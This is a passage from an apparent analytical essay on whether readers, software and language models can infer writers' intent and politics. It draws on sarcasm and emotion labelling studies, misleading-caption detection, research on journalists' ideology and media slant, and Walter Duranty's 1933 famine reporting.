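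Belief, desire and plan also overlap more than the theory implies. Mint had an F1 score of 0.763 when classifying intent as harmful or unharmful. F1 combines precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1. Removing the component for any one of the three lowered the score by only about 0.005, while removing all three lowered it by more than 0.035. Any two of them apparently supply most of what the third would have added.

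Wang and colleagues also tested whether the labels help with other tasks. They gave Mint's output to three existing programs for detecting fake news and tested them on celebrity stories. The programs' F1 scores, averaged over real and fake items, rose from 0.793 to 0.800, from 0.791 to 0.808 and from 0.791 to 0.807. GPT-3.5 scored lower than all three, but it improved from 0.539 to 0.609 when it answered the questions about intent first. Programs that predict a story's popularity also improved.

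These gains are small for the specialised detectors but consistent, and a fact-checking service might want them. They show that the labels carry information the detectors weren't already using, but not that the labels are true of the writers. If "economic interest" meant "reads like clickbait", it would still help to find invented celebrity stories, because many of those read like clickbait. The detectors were also tested only with and without the labels, not with equally detailed labels that described only tone or genre, so we can't tell whether the gains depend on the labels being about intent.

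If the labels described writers' minds, they should predict something those writers did outside the article, such as what they told an editor or whether they corrected an error. Wang and colleagues instead looked at how readers responded after publication. On three topics, they found that articles labelled as written for psychological fulfilment often got more discussion on Reddit, and that those labelled as serving the public interest generally got the least, except on guns. These results don't test whether the labels describe writers' minds, because a writer's desires don't determine how readers respond.

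### Why study perceived intent at all?

Wang and colleagues are open about this limit. They say at the start that the real intent may be "difficult or even impossible to acquire" and that they study perceived intent, from the recipient's point of view. In an appendix they add that, if researchers can get at a person's internal states directly, through interviews or questionnaires, there is no reason not to. They give three situations in which researchers can't:

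- the person is under pressure not to tell the truth, especially about a motive that isn't noble;
- the researchers have difficulty reaching the person;
- there are too many people to interview.

They then argue that inferring intent is still possible, because people ordinarily perceive one another's intentions and researchers already infer the aims of governments, terrorists and social media users from what those groups publish. They also think that how people perceive information is the key to communication.

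That last reason is a good one for studying perceived intent for its own sake. If half of a newspaper's readers think its reporters are after clicks, the paper has the same problem whether those readers are right or wrong. NewsInt's human labels are the right kind of data for this purpose, although labels for more than 200 articles would help. They resemble the best guess of a well-informed reader, which, according to hypothetical intentionalists, determines what some texts mean.

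The three practical reasons justify much less. If there are too many writers to interview, researchers can interview a sample and see how often the labels are right. Writers are also seldom impossible to reach, since most articles have a byline and many reporters answer email. The pressure to lie is a more serious obstacle, because a reporter who slanted a story for money won't say so in a questionnaire. But it applies mainly to motives that would discredit the reporter. Most reporters would have no reason to hide whether they were for or against a library closure, at least if they could answer in confidence.

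Labels of perceived intent could stand in for labels of the writer's actual intent if readers were usually right. Wang and colleagues treat agreement among people as a sign that the labels are reliable, and people who agree about a writer's intent may also be right about it.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between readers is some evidence that their answers are right, because two readers who answer the same yes-or-no question differently can't both be right. How strong that evidence is depends on why they agree.

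Suppose each reader judges correctly with probability a, whatever the truth is, and that readers make their mistakes independently of one another. Two readers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

With agreement of 82%, as in the estimate for NewsInt, the equation has two solutions, a = 0.9 and a = 0.1. The labellers could have identified harmful intent correctly nine times out of ten or only once in ten, because readers who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as readers who are nearly always right. We usually dismiss the second solution because we assume that people can't be so bad at judging one another. That assumption is probably true in general, but the agreement figure doesn't support it.

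Independence is the weaker assumption, because all the readers see the same words, so misleading words mislead everybody. If Reyes meant the line about the council chamber as a compliment, as in the imagined diary, a hundred readers would still agree that she was criticising the council, and they would all be wrong. Shared conventions, a shared dislike of politicians and the tendency to give too little weight to a writer's instructions could all cause such errors, and adding more readers wouldn't correct them.

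To find out how large these shared errors are, we need cases in which someone knows what the writer meant.

### Sarcasm that readers missed

People on social media can say whether they were being sarcastic, and they have little reason to lie about it. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones that they had already posted. Each person also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing sincerely, which made careless answers easier to spot. A linguist then removed submissions with unclear explanations, leaving 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 sincere ones.

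Three readers then judged each tweet in a test set, and the majority decided. The readers all shared the same gender and country, to limit cultural misunderstandings.

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Writer was sincere | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). They called 111 tweets sarcastic, but the writers had meant 50 of those (45%) sincerely. Readers were right about 83% of all the tweets, and would have been right about 81% if they had called every tweet sincere.

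Still, a reader's impression is decent evidence of what a writer meant. Readers called a tweet sarcastic 70% of the time when it was and 13% of the time when it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5. When readers called a tweet in the test set sarcastic, the chance that it was rose from 19% to 55%.

One of the tweets thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh and added that the author hadn't disappointed. The person who posted it explained that the author had berated them there for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore. Readers couldn't have worked that out from the tweet alone, though a friend who had been in the queue would have understood it immediately.

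This experiment can't settle whether agreement implies accuracy, because the readers didn't agree much. Pairs of readers had kappas of 0.36 to 0.39, well below the 0.63 for NewsInt. It does show that a majority vote, which was also used to combine NewsInt's labels for the comparison with GPT-3.5, can hide a lot of error. Tests of software on older collections of tweets had understated the problem. Programs with F1 scores of up to 0.874 on those collections scored at most 0.364 on this one, against 0.616 for the human readers. The older collections took their labels from outside readers, from hashtags such as #sarcasm, or from both, and Oprea and Magdy suspect that this made them biased or too easy. None of the tweets that people sent in for this experiment had such a hashtag.

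Oprea and Magdy (2019) compared the two kinds of label more directly in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*. They built programs that classified a tweet as sarcastic or not using only the same person's earlier tweets. When the labels came from the writers' own hashtags, the best of these programs had an F1 score of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a program that used the tweet itself. When the labels came from outside readers, the best score from earlier tweets alone was 0.546. People who are often sarcastic seem to stay that way, but their habits are a much poorer guide to what strangers will find sarcastic.

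These two results came from different collections, so Oprea and Magdy took the 701 tweets labelled by readers and labelled them again by hashtag. The best F1 score rose to 0.827, but some of that rise probably has nothing to do with intention. Readers had judged only 27% of the tweets sarcastic, whereas 58% carried one of the hashtags, and F1 tends to be higher when there are more positive cases. If it was calculated for the sarcastic tweets alone, calling every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.43 with the readers' labels and 0.73 with the hashtags. The test set also had only 62 tweets. Readers had called 217 tweets sincere even though their writers had attached a tag such as #sarcasm, and that conflict is harder to explain away.

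For journalism, this suggests that we may be able to infer intentions from a writer's earlier work that we can't infer from one article. However, the earlier work would have to reflect the writer's own choices. Reyes's forty stories for the same city editor might instead help us predict what that editor will ask for next.

### Asking people what they had expressed

Sarcasm is a special case, because a sarcastic writer deliberately says something they don't mean. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested readers on more ordinary posts. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Six readers then did the same for each post. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google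 and Anthropic also labelled the posts.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These averages over all the emotions are low. When most readers saw an emotion in a post, its author had usually not marked it, and readers missed more than two thirds of the emotions that authors had marked. Some of the errors must be near misses, such as "joy" for "excitement", because there were 27 emotions to choose from. But when Li and colleagues merged these into seven broad groups, the F1 scores rose only to between 0.45 and 0.54.

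Readers did well when a post named its emotion, such as a joyful post that included the word "happy", but badly when they had to infer the emotion from the situation. One person introduced a new pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, but the text named none of these. News reports are much more like the post about Toki, because reporters learn to leave out words like "happy".

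The language models got closer to the authors than people did because they selected more emotions and so found more of the authors' own. As the table shows, their precision was no better than that of similar readers.

This is also the closest thing here to a direct test of agreement. For the average emotion, all five models gave the same answer on 84% of posts, while all the human readers of a post did so on 70%. The models were also generally more consistent with one another on a second measure. But their labels matched those of the posts' authors with an F1 of only 0.40, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Some of the agreement is trivial, because most posts clearly don't express grief or embarrassment. Even so, the models agreed with one another more than with the authors, probably in part because companies train them on similar text in similar ways. Their errors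 aren't independent, so five models' labels are weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

Readers similar to the writer did better than different ones, but only by 0.30 to 0.28 when Li and colleagues compared readers individually. Under the principle of humanity, readers should put themselves in the writer's position, and sharing the writer's age, gender and race apparently helps them do so only slightly. Telling the models about the author's background made almost no practical difference.

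The writers' own labels aren't perfect either. Two of the researchers thought 9% of them plainly didn't fit the post, and several writers had marked "neutral" on posts full of emotional language. Perhaps those writers were careless, or perhaps they write that way without feeling much. The instructions asked which emotions the post expressed, and someone can express delight at a colleague's promotion without feeling any. So readers had trouble judging what the writer thought the text conveyed, which is one of the easier things to infer. Judging what the writer felt would presumably have been harder.

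### Deciding the intent first

A third way to get a known answer is to assign the intent and then produce the text. *Seeing Through Deception* built its 12,000 items from 2,000 photographs with captions and articles from trustworthy news outlets. For each, the language model GPT-4o played a news creator with a desired influence, chosen from eight areas such as political polarisation or public health, and a plan for achieving it. It then wrote a new caption or described a new picture for an image generator to make. Some versions were slightly misleading, some were seriously misleading, and others just rephrased the original.

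One photograph shows people laying flowers near the place in Ukraine where Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down in 2014. The slightly misleading caption describes them as "seemingly indifferent" to the crash site, and the seriously misleading one describes them as celebrating.

Fourteen models, released in 2024 and 2025, then tried to tell which items were misleading. How well they did depended heavily on what else they could see. These are the figures for GPT-4o on misleading captions:

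| What the model could see | Slightly misleading captions detected | Seriously misleading captions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 21.8% | 51.6% |
| Caption and original article | 63.4% | 88.4% |
| All three | 70.2% | 93.3% |

With only the photograph and caption, which is what someone scrolling past would see, the model missed nearly four in five of the slightly misleading captions. Most of the improvement came from giving it the original article. Newer models would probably score higher, but no model can tell from a photograph of people by a roadside whether they have just put down flowers or are only standing there.

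The original article shows what happened, so the model can use it to detect that the caption departs from events, but it isn't evidence about the creator's mind. An honest caption writer who misread the photograph could also write "seemingly indifferent", and that caption would fail the same comparison. Every error in this dataset was deliberate, unlike many errors in a newsroom, so a program can score well at detecting "misleading intent" by detecting errors.

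People showed both high agreement and high accuracy on a version of this task. Three graduate students compared 120 of the rewritten captions with the originals and judged whether each could mislead a reader. Their majority verdict matched the intended label 99.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. For altered pictures, the figures were 89.2% and 0.70. Their disagreements were nearly always about slight distortions. But unlike the people who labelled NewsInt, the students could see the originals and were asked about an item's effect on readers.

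Inferring what the creator wanted was harder for most models. Given the list of eight areas, the best model had an F1 score of 75% for captions and 55% for pictures. Even the 75% somewhat overstates its ability, because a program could do fairly well by always including "psychological and emotional manipulation", which was among the aims of 87% of the slightly misleading captions and 96% of the seriously misleading ones.

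The models were also easy to influence. GPT-4o correctly identified 71% of misleading items in the ordinary version of the test. It identified 88% when the prompt suggested that the item might contain deliberate distortions, and 29% when the prompt suggested that the content was reliable. The first hint also cut its accuracy on honest items from 82% to 61%. Both prompts instructed it to rely on the visual and textual evidence. A sentence in a prompt shouldn't outweigh the contents of the news item to this extent, even though Bayes' rule allows a prior to affect the conclusion. NewsInt's questions about what the author "desires" and whether the author "intends" to change readers' beliefs may have a similar effect, making a model that has just answered several of them more likely to find a scheme.

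*Seeing Through Deception* criticises NewsInt and similar datasets for relying on readers' ideas of what a creator intended. Its own labels record an instruction to a language model, much as the label on a Castro essay recorded an instruction to a student, so we can't use them to measure how often people who write misleading captions mean to mislead.

None of these experiments checked readers' judgments of professional news reports against confidential answers from the reporters who wrote them. For such a test, reporters could answer the eight questions about their own stories on the day they filed them, while they still remembered, and mark which sentences an editor had added. Even a few hundred stories would show which of NewsInt's labels readers can judge.

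Wang and colleagues also suggest improving the software by giving it information about the writer, such as who funds them and what political stance they took in earlier work. This should help for the same reason that old tweets help to predict sarcasm. It could also lead to the mistake made by the critic who found the new astronomy in Donne's poem because he knew that Donne had read it. If Reyes's record suggests that she favours public spending, the software may label her next ten stories accordingly. If those labels are then added to her record, the software's confidence about her politics will rise each time without any new evidence.

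## Surveys that compare journalists' politics with their news decisions

Researchers can also start with what journalists believe and look for signs of those beliefs in their work. An article can reveal a reporter's politics only to the extent that liberal and conservative reporters produce different news.

### Hypothetical and real decisions

For *News Decisions* (1996), Thomas Patterson and Wolfgang Donsbach surveyed daily news journalists in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Sweden. They asked each journalist what they would do in particular newsroom situations, then compared the political lean of the answers with the journalist's own politics. They found a modest correlation, even among journalists whose employers had to be neutral by law or tradition. The correlation was stronger at newspapers than in broadcasting, and strongest in countries where partisanship was an accepted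 part of the news.

Journalists' political beliefs are reflected in the news decisions they choose in a questionnaire, but they may decide differently when they work on real stories. Journalists who state their politics in the same survey may choose decisions that fit, which would exaggerate the correlation, while those who want to look impartial may avoid such decisions, which would weaken it.

In a 2020 study in *Science Advances*, Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles compared journalists' politics with a real news decision. As they explain in Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal*, they first sent a survey about political beliefs to more than 13,000 political journalists at American newspapers, and about 13% answered. Of those who identified with a side, eight in ten were liberals or Democrats. But about a quarter claimed to be independent, and a third of those who answered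 the survey skipped the question about ideology.

The researchers filled the gaps by estimating journalists' ideology from the accounts they followed on Twitter. According to *Not fake news* (Rosenberg, 2020), eight students found Twitter accounts for about half of the journalists on the original list. Among journalists who had also answered the survey, the estimates correlated well with their answers. The estimates placed the average journalist to the left of Barack Obama.

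The researchers then emailed the journalists, posing as a staffer for someone about to run for the state legislature, and asked if they wanted to interview the candidate. The emails were identical except for a short biography, which presented the candidate as a strong conservative, a moderate conservative, a moderate progressive or a strong progressive. Strong conservatives were 0.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply than strong progressives (p = 0.87). Neither the journalists' own ideology nor their county's 2016 vote made a clear difference.

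The estimate and its p-value of 0.87 imply a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of anything from about 5 points against strong conservatives to about 4 points in their favour. Journalists clearly weren't refusing to deal with conservatives, but they could still have had a small bias.

In the abstract for a talk in December of that year, on what seems to be the same research, Hassell (2018) reported that a survey and an audit had found political reporters and editors more willing to express interest in covering a candidate who shared their ideology and party. The paper published later found no such preference in either the survey or the emails. The null result may therefore depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

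If the published result is right, liberal and conservative reporters are about equally likely to reply to a conservative candidate, so a reporter's choice of interviewee is almost no evidence of their politics.

### Choosing a story and writing it

An experiment on which stories reporters cover can't detect slant in how they write them. A reporter who agrees to interview a conservative may be planning a flattering profile or a hostile one. Any reporter in Marlow would have covered the library vote, whatever they thought of it. Reyes's story leans against the council because it includes the sentence about the refurbished chamber.

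The email experiment also tested only some coverage decisions. Hassell told Rosenberg that the team wanted something between stories so compelling that everybody has to run them and those that aren't news at all. A new candidate for the state legislature fits that description, but reporters might be less even-handed about a scandal, which the researchers thought it would be unethical to invent.

Hassell's team did test wording separately, as they describe in The Conversation's *Claims of ideological bias among the media may be overblown*. They asked journalists to rate the ideology of their own newspaper and of seven well-known outlets, and used the second set of ratings to correct for differences in what the journalists considered moderate. This gave them ideology scores for nearly 700 newspapers. They then used a program to score the emotional tone of the available stories about President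 Trump's first 100 days, on a scale where a neutral story gets 50 out of 100. Tone varied only slightly with the newspaper's ideology. A paper on the far left of the ideology scale, one in the centre and one on the far right all scored close to 50.

This is good evidence that most papers weren't openly supportive or hostile. But an article can be slanted without emotional language. "In March the council approved $2.1 million to refurbish its own chamber" would probably count as neutral, though it does more than any other sentence to make the council look bad. The test also compared newspapers, so it can't show whether an individual reporter's beliefs affected the tone.

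### Whom journalists follow and what they write

To connect individual journalists with their own words, Wihbey, Dias Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter*, collected about 500,000 articles by 1,047 journalists at 25 American outlets. They estimated the ideology of each journalist's Twitter feed from the accounts the journalist followed. They also compiled 57 phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "marriage equality", and 57 typical of Republicans, such as "burdensome regulations", and scored the journalist's writing as

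log[(uses of Republican phrases + 1) / (uses of Democratic phrases + 1)]

A score of zero means the journalist used both kinds equally often. Among journalists at the same outlet, those with mostly conservative feeds wrote about a quarter of a standard deviation more conservatively than those with mostly liberal feeds. This compares feeds two standard deviations apart, so each standard deviation in the feed corresponds to about an eighth of a standard deviation in the writing. Wihbey, Kenneth Joseph and David Lazer later published a fuller version, *The social silos of journalism?* (2019), covering 644 journalists and more than 300,000 articles.

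Neither measure captures belief directly. Jeremy Peters of The New York Times was among the journalists who followed the most right-leaning accounts, but he often covered Republicans and would have needed to follow them whatever his own views. Most observers wouldn't call David Sanger, who covers national security for the same paper, partisan, yet he had one of the most left-leaning feeds and some of the most right-leaning text. Phrases such as "nuclear deal with Iran" and "state sponsor of terrorism" were among those most typical of Republicans in Congress, and a national security reporter can hardly avoid them.

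A reporter's beat can therefore hide a connection between belief and text, as it may have done for Sanger, or create a false one. A reporter who covers Republicans will probably both follow them on Twitter and use their phrases. *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?* (Srinivasan, 2021) partly addressed this problem by comparing journalists with the same employer and beat. Ideology estimated from Twitter still predicted slant. An ideological gap as large as the one between senators Cory Booker and Mitt Romney predicted a difference in slant about as large as the one between the average New York Times journalist and the average Fox News journalist. But beats such as "politics" are broad, and two reporters on that beat may cover different parties.

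### What a weak correlation permits

Suppose that the correlation between journalists' beliefs and their news decisions is 0.15, a little stronger than the link that Wihbey and colleagues found between feeds and writing. If both are normally distributed and we measure each in standard deviations from the average journalist, then

expected belief = 0.15 × lean of decisions

If Reyes's decisions lean one standard deviation to the left, we should expect her beliefs to lean only 0.15 standard deviations to the left. The probability that she is to the left of the average journalist rises from 50% to 56%. If her decisions lean two standard deviations to the left, the probability rises to 62%, but only about one journalist in 44 makes decisions that lean that far.

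The comparison is with other journalists, and most American political journalists seem to be liberal. If Reyes's decisions leaned one standard deviation to the right, our best guess would be that she was slightly less liberal than her colleagues, and she would probably still be liberal by the standards of national politics.

A correlation of 0.15 is a poor basis for deciding what any one journalist believes, but it can still be important. In a survey of 1,000 journalists, a correlation that large would almost never arise by chance, and it could noticeably affect the news if most journalists leaned the same way.

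### Employers, readers and owners

The best recent evidence on how much writers affect slant comes from journalists who changed jobs. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) trained a language model on articles that American politicians had tweeted, to estimate from an article's text whether a Republican or a Democrat had shared it. They then used the model to score nine million newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

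Boxell and colleagues found that when journalists moved between newspapers, their slant changed by about 77% of the difference between the two papers. It wouldn't have changed at all if they wrote the same way wherever they worked, and it would have changed by the whole difference if they fully matched each paper's slant. For example, if Reyes left a paper with an average score of 0.40 for one with an average of 0.50, we should expect her own average to rise by nearly 0.08.

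The change appeared in the first article at the new paper and didn't grow afterwards. The average slant of the journalists' topics hardly changed, so a switch to more conservative or liberal topics doesn't explain it. A reporter's politics presumably don't change that quickly, so most of the difference must have another cause, such as editing, house rules or the reporter's sense of what the new editor wants.

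Srinivasan, by contrast, studied 1,091 journalists who had written for more than one of eight news websites and found that, on average, their slant didn't change with the outlet. But most of the outlets they moved between were very similar, which makes any change hard to detect. Among those who covered politics or wrote opinion pieces, slant changed by almost exactly the full difference between outlets. Inexperienced journalists also adapted, while experienced ones didn't. Both studies therefore indicate that a political reporter's slant depends heavily on the employer, but their results for other reporters differ. Individuals may matter more in broadcasting. Boxell and colleagues cite a 2025 study of French television and radio by Julia Cagé and others, in which hosts and journalists accounted for much of the variation in slant.

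An outlet's slant may reflect what its readers want. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) compared the language of American daily newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, and estimated that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in slant between papers. Owners seemed to matter much less. According to NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?*, companies that owned several papers tailored each one's language to its market. If a paper in a conservative town calls the estate tax the "death tax", that may be better evidence of the town's politics than of the reporter's.

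Readers' preferences explain only part of a paper's slant. Hassell, Miles and Reuning found that the ideology of a newsroom affected its paper's slant after they allowed for the politics of the area. Boxell and colleagues estimate that journalists account for about 14% of the variation in average slant between papers, not far below the 20% that Gentzkow and Shapiro attributed to readers.

### Hiring people who already agree

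Journalists often say that nobody tells them what to write, and many are surely right. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that the press can still serve powerful interests. On their account, ownership, advertising, reliance on official sources and organised complaints all push American news in the same direction. This seldom requires censorship, because news organisations select people who already hold the expected views, and others come to adopt them. In a 1996 BBC interview, Chomsky told the journalist Andrew Marr that he was sure Marr believed everything he was saying, but that Marr wouldn't be sitting there if he believed something different.

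If Herman and Chomsky are right, a reader who infers that Marr believes what he says will be correct, but Marr's belief doesn't explain why the audience heard that view. If he had believed something else, another journalist would have had his job and expressed that view instead. We might also learn more about his beliefs from evidence about hiring than from his articles, just as we could learn more from an editor's decision to give Reyes the critical library story than from the story itself.

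There is some evidence of selection. Boxell and colleagues report that, among journalists registered with one of the two main parties, the share of Republicans was about twice as high at The Wall Street Journal as at The New York Times, though both papers hire in the same city. But papers can't be getting the slant they want only by hiring people who already write that way, because journalists' writing changes too much, and too quickly, when they move to another paper.

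The media scholar Daniel Hallin objected that Herman and Chomsky paid too little attention to journalists' professional standards. The email experiment supports his objection, since mostly liberal reporters treated conservative and progressive candidates the same. Other critics complain that their theory is hard to refute, because an article that supports official policy counts as evidence for the theory, while one that attacks official policy can be treated as a tolerated exception.

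The liberal majority in newsrooms suggests that owners do not hire for their own views, since they would presumably employ more conservatives if they did. This may not be evidence against Herman and Chomsky's theory, which mainly concerns assumptions that both parties share, especially about American foreign policy. A liberal and a conservative reporter may both accept those assumptions, and no measure that runs from Democrat to Republican would detect it. Rosenberg raises a similar problem with the email experiment, using Hallin's own distinction between views that everyone in the mainstream accepts, views open to legitimate debate and views that journalists treat as unacceptable. All four fictional candidates held views of the second kind. To test Herman and Chomsky's theory, the researchers would have needed a candidate whom both parties considered unacceptable.

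The evidence about owners has the same weakness. Boxell and colleagues found that after newspapers were sold, their slant didn't move towards that of their new owners' other papers. But they measured slant on the scale from Democrat to Republican, and they followed the papers only until the year after the sale, while hiring a different kind of reporter could take much longer.

### One article and hundreds

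Boxell and colleagues also matched about a third of their journalists to voter registration records, so we can estimate how well one article indicates its writer's party. Articles by registered Republicans had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.45 for registered Democrats. This difference is small relative to the variation among articles within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.28.

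If scores are roughly normally distributed, a Republican's article is about 1.5 times as likely as a Democrat's to score one standard deviation to the right of the midpoint between the two parties' averages. Republicans wrote 27% of the articles by members of the two parties, so the probability that a Republican wrote an article with this score is 36%. Although the article is distinctly conservative, its writer is still more likely to be a Democrat.

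A reader who knows which paper ran the article learns even less about the journalist's politics from the text. More than four fifths of the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' average scores corresponds to differences between the papers they wrote for. The remaining difference gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

Reading more articles should help, because chance differences between them tend to cancel out. How much it helps depends on what else the articles have in common. If each article's lean has a correlation of r with the writer's beliefs, and any two articles by the same writer have a correlation of c with each other, then the average lean of n articles has a correlation with the writer's beliefs of

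r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

The table shows the result when r is 0.15. In the middle column, the articles share only the writer's beliefs, so c is r², or 0.0225. In the right-hand column, they also share an editor and a beat, so I use a higher c of 0.2, which is an invented value.

| Number of articles | Share only the writer's beliefs | Also share an editor and a beat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
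| 10 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

When a writer's articles share an editor and a beat, their correlation with the writer's beliefs never exceeds 0.34, however many we read. After the first hundred, more articles only help us measure the combined influence of writer, editor and beat more precisely. If the articles shared only the writer's beliefs, a hundred would be an excellent guide to those beliefs.

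In the model that Boxell and colleagues fitted to their newspaper data, about half of the variation in slant was between articles by the same journalist in the same job. The journalist's own preferences accounted for 10% of the total. Averaging hundreds of articles from one job would remove nearly all of the variation between those articles, but the journalist's preferences would still explain only about a fifth of what was left.

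Articles from several jobs are more useful, because they show which features of a journalist's work stay the same when the employer changes. Boxell and colleagues estimated this lasting component for each journalist and found that it was generally further to the right for Republicans. But the effect of party is small. Their model predicts that replacing an entirely Democratic profession with an entirely Republican one, while keeping each group of outlets the same size, would move the average article by 0.21 standard deviations.

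They also caution that the lasting component may include a journalist's sources, expertise and writing style as well as ideology. If Reyes's stories lean the same way at three papers, the lean probably comes from her rather than her editors. But she may have kept the same contacts in the public-sector unions and be repeating what they tell her.

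## Walter Duranty's report on the Soviet famine, 1933

Studies of slant report averages over thousands of articles. But for a few famous articles, historians have enough evidence of the writer's private opinions to ask what the writer believed at the time.

Walter Duranty was The New York Times's Moscow correspondent from 1921 to 1934. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government took so much grain from the newly collectivised countryside that millions died of hunger, many of them in Ukraine. Analysts at Britain's Foreign & Commonwealth Office put the consensus among historians at 3–6 million Ukrainian deaths. Duranty told his readers on 31 March 1933 that there was no famine.

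### The article

Duranty was answering Gareth Jones, a Welshman who had worked for the former British prime minister David Lloyd George and had just walked through villages in Ukraine. According to the New York Evening Post's *Famine grips Russia Millions Dying. Idle on Rise, Says Briton* (1933), Jones had told reporters in Berlin that the famine was proving as disastrous as the one in 1921, when millions died.

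Duranty (1933), in *Russians Hungry, But Not Starving*, called Jones's report of famine "a big scare story". He credited Jones with "a keen and active mind" and good Russian, but thought him hasty. Jones had walked forty miles near Kharkov and seen nobody dead or dying, and Duranty considered this an inadequate sample of such a big country. Duranty added that foreigners had been wrongly predicting the end of Soviet rule since the civil war. One British "eyewitness" had reported rows of corpses in a Moscow square after a mutiny that never happened. Duranty had a point, and a letter in The Spectator (1930) had already blamed the mutiny story on Russian émigrés.

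Duranty then gave what he called the facts. Food was seriously short throughout the country, and conditions were "definitely bad" in Ukraine, the North Caucasus and the lower Volga. He denied that anyone was starving or had starved to death, but reported "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition". He blamed the shortage on the mismanagement of collective farming and a conspiracy among agricultural officials. He predicted that food would now become more plentiful in every village and that only a failure of the next harvest would threaten famine.

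The concession about disease comes close to describing a famine, since many famine victims die of infections that hunger has left them too weak to resist. Jones made much the same complaint in a reply that the Times printed in May, writing that censorship had turned the Moscow correspondents into "masters of euphemism and understatement" (Mace 1988, *The Politics of Famine*).

A reader in 1933 could easily tell that Duranty was arguing that Jones was wrong and the Soviet government secure, and that he meant readers to accept both claims. A careful reader could also infer that he believed many people were dying for lack of food, because he admitted it in an article meant mainly to play the problem down. He compared the Soviet leaders to generals who order attacks with heavy casualties, and wrote that "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs". That remark makes sense only if he thought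 there were casualties. It doesn't show that he approved of the casualties, and he called the leaders fanatics in the same paragraph. The reader couldn't tell whether he believed his own statement that there was no famine.

### What Duranty said in private

Critics most often cite evidence from September 1933, when Duranty had just toured Ukraine and the North Caucasus. William Strang, a British embassy diplomat, reported to London that Duranty thought it "quite possible" that 10 million people had died "directly or indirectly from lack of food" in the past year. Eugene Lyons, the United Press correspondent in Moscow, recalled that Duranty also gave his colleagues a startlingly high figure over dinner. Mace quotes Lyons as saying that Duranty left these figures out of his articles about the tour. The articles did admit that hard conditions had "decimated the peasantry", but emphasised the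 good harvest. So by September Duranty was keeping from his readers a death toll that he thought quite possible. Private messages later exposed a similar gap between private views and public reporting at Fox News.

The figure Duranty gave Strang doesn't prove what he believed in March. People kept dying for months after the article appeared, and he toured the region himself before giving the figure. Suppose that, after the tour, there was a 60% chance he would give a figure like this if he had known in March that people were starving, and a 50% chance if he hadn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability that he knew to about 55%.

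"Quite possible" suggests that 10 million was an upper limit more than a best estimate. In July, Strang had called that figure "fantastic" and thought the true number impossible to guess. "Directly or indirectly" could cover deaths from disease as well as starvation, a distinction Duranty had drawn in March.

Two earlier records are closer in time to the article but less informative. In December 1932 Duranty told an American diplomat in Paris that he was deeply pessimistic about the growing food shortages. That is consistent with the March article, which also describes a serious shortage. On 19 March 1933, after meeting Duranty in Moscow, Jones wrote in his diary that he didn't trust him and that Duranty still believed in collectivisation. This concerns Duranty's view of the policy, not how many people he thought were dying.

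What other people in Moscow knew is better evidence of what Duranty believed in March. He wrote that he had made "exhaustive inquiries" at foreign embassies and among British specialists. On 9 April Strang reported that letters to the British embassy described starvation, and one from Ukraine mentioned cannibalism. Malcolm Muggeridge, who had travelled to Ukraine for the Manchester Guardian without permission, recalled many years later that everybody in Moscow knew about the famine. Mace thinks Jones himself relied mainly on what diplomats and correspondents had told him. Either Duranty's inquiries were much less exhaustive than he claimed, or he had probably heard good evidence that people were starving. The article is unreliable either way, but it is likely to be a lie only if he had heard that evidence.

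### Writing under a censor

Soviet censors had to approve every telegram before the post office would send it. Duranty explained in *The Spectator* (1932) that correspondents could mail their articles uncensored, but the authorities would hold them responsible for the contents. *First-hand Accounts* (Vessey, 2022) describes the other controls. Visas lasted six months, and anyone who left the country needed a new one to return. The authorities had refused to readmit a German correspondent in 1929 and deported a Canadian in 1932. From March to September 1933, they barred most foreign journalists from travelling to the famine regions.

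In December 1932 Duranty told Strang that Soviet emissaries had accused him of stabbing them in the back just as the United States seemed more likely to recognise the Soviet Union, and had warned him that the consequences might be serious. But he had already written in mid-November that there was "neither famine nor hunger", so this warning probably doesn't explain why he began to deny the famine.

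Lyons described more direct pressure at the time of Jones's story. Several British engineers were about to go on trial in Moscow, and the American correspondents needed the censors' goodwill to cover the trial. Lyons wrote in 1937 that they met the censor, Konstantin Umansky, in a hotel room and bargained over how to deny the famine. He said they "admitted enough to soothe our consciences" while making Jones out to be a liar. If Duranty took part, the correspondents may have negotiated the phrase "diseases due to malnutrition".

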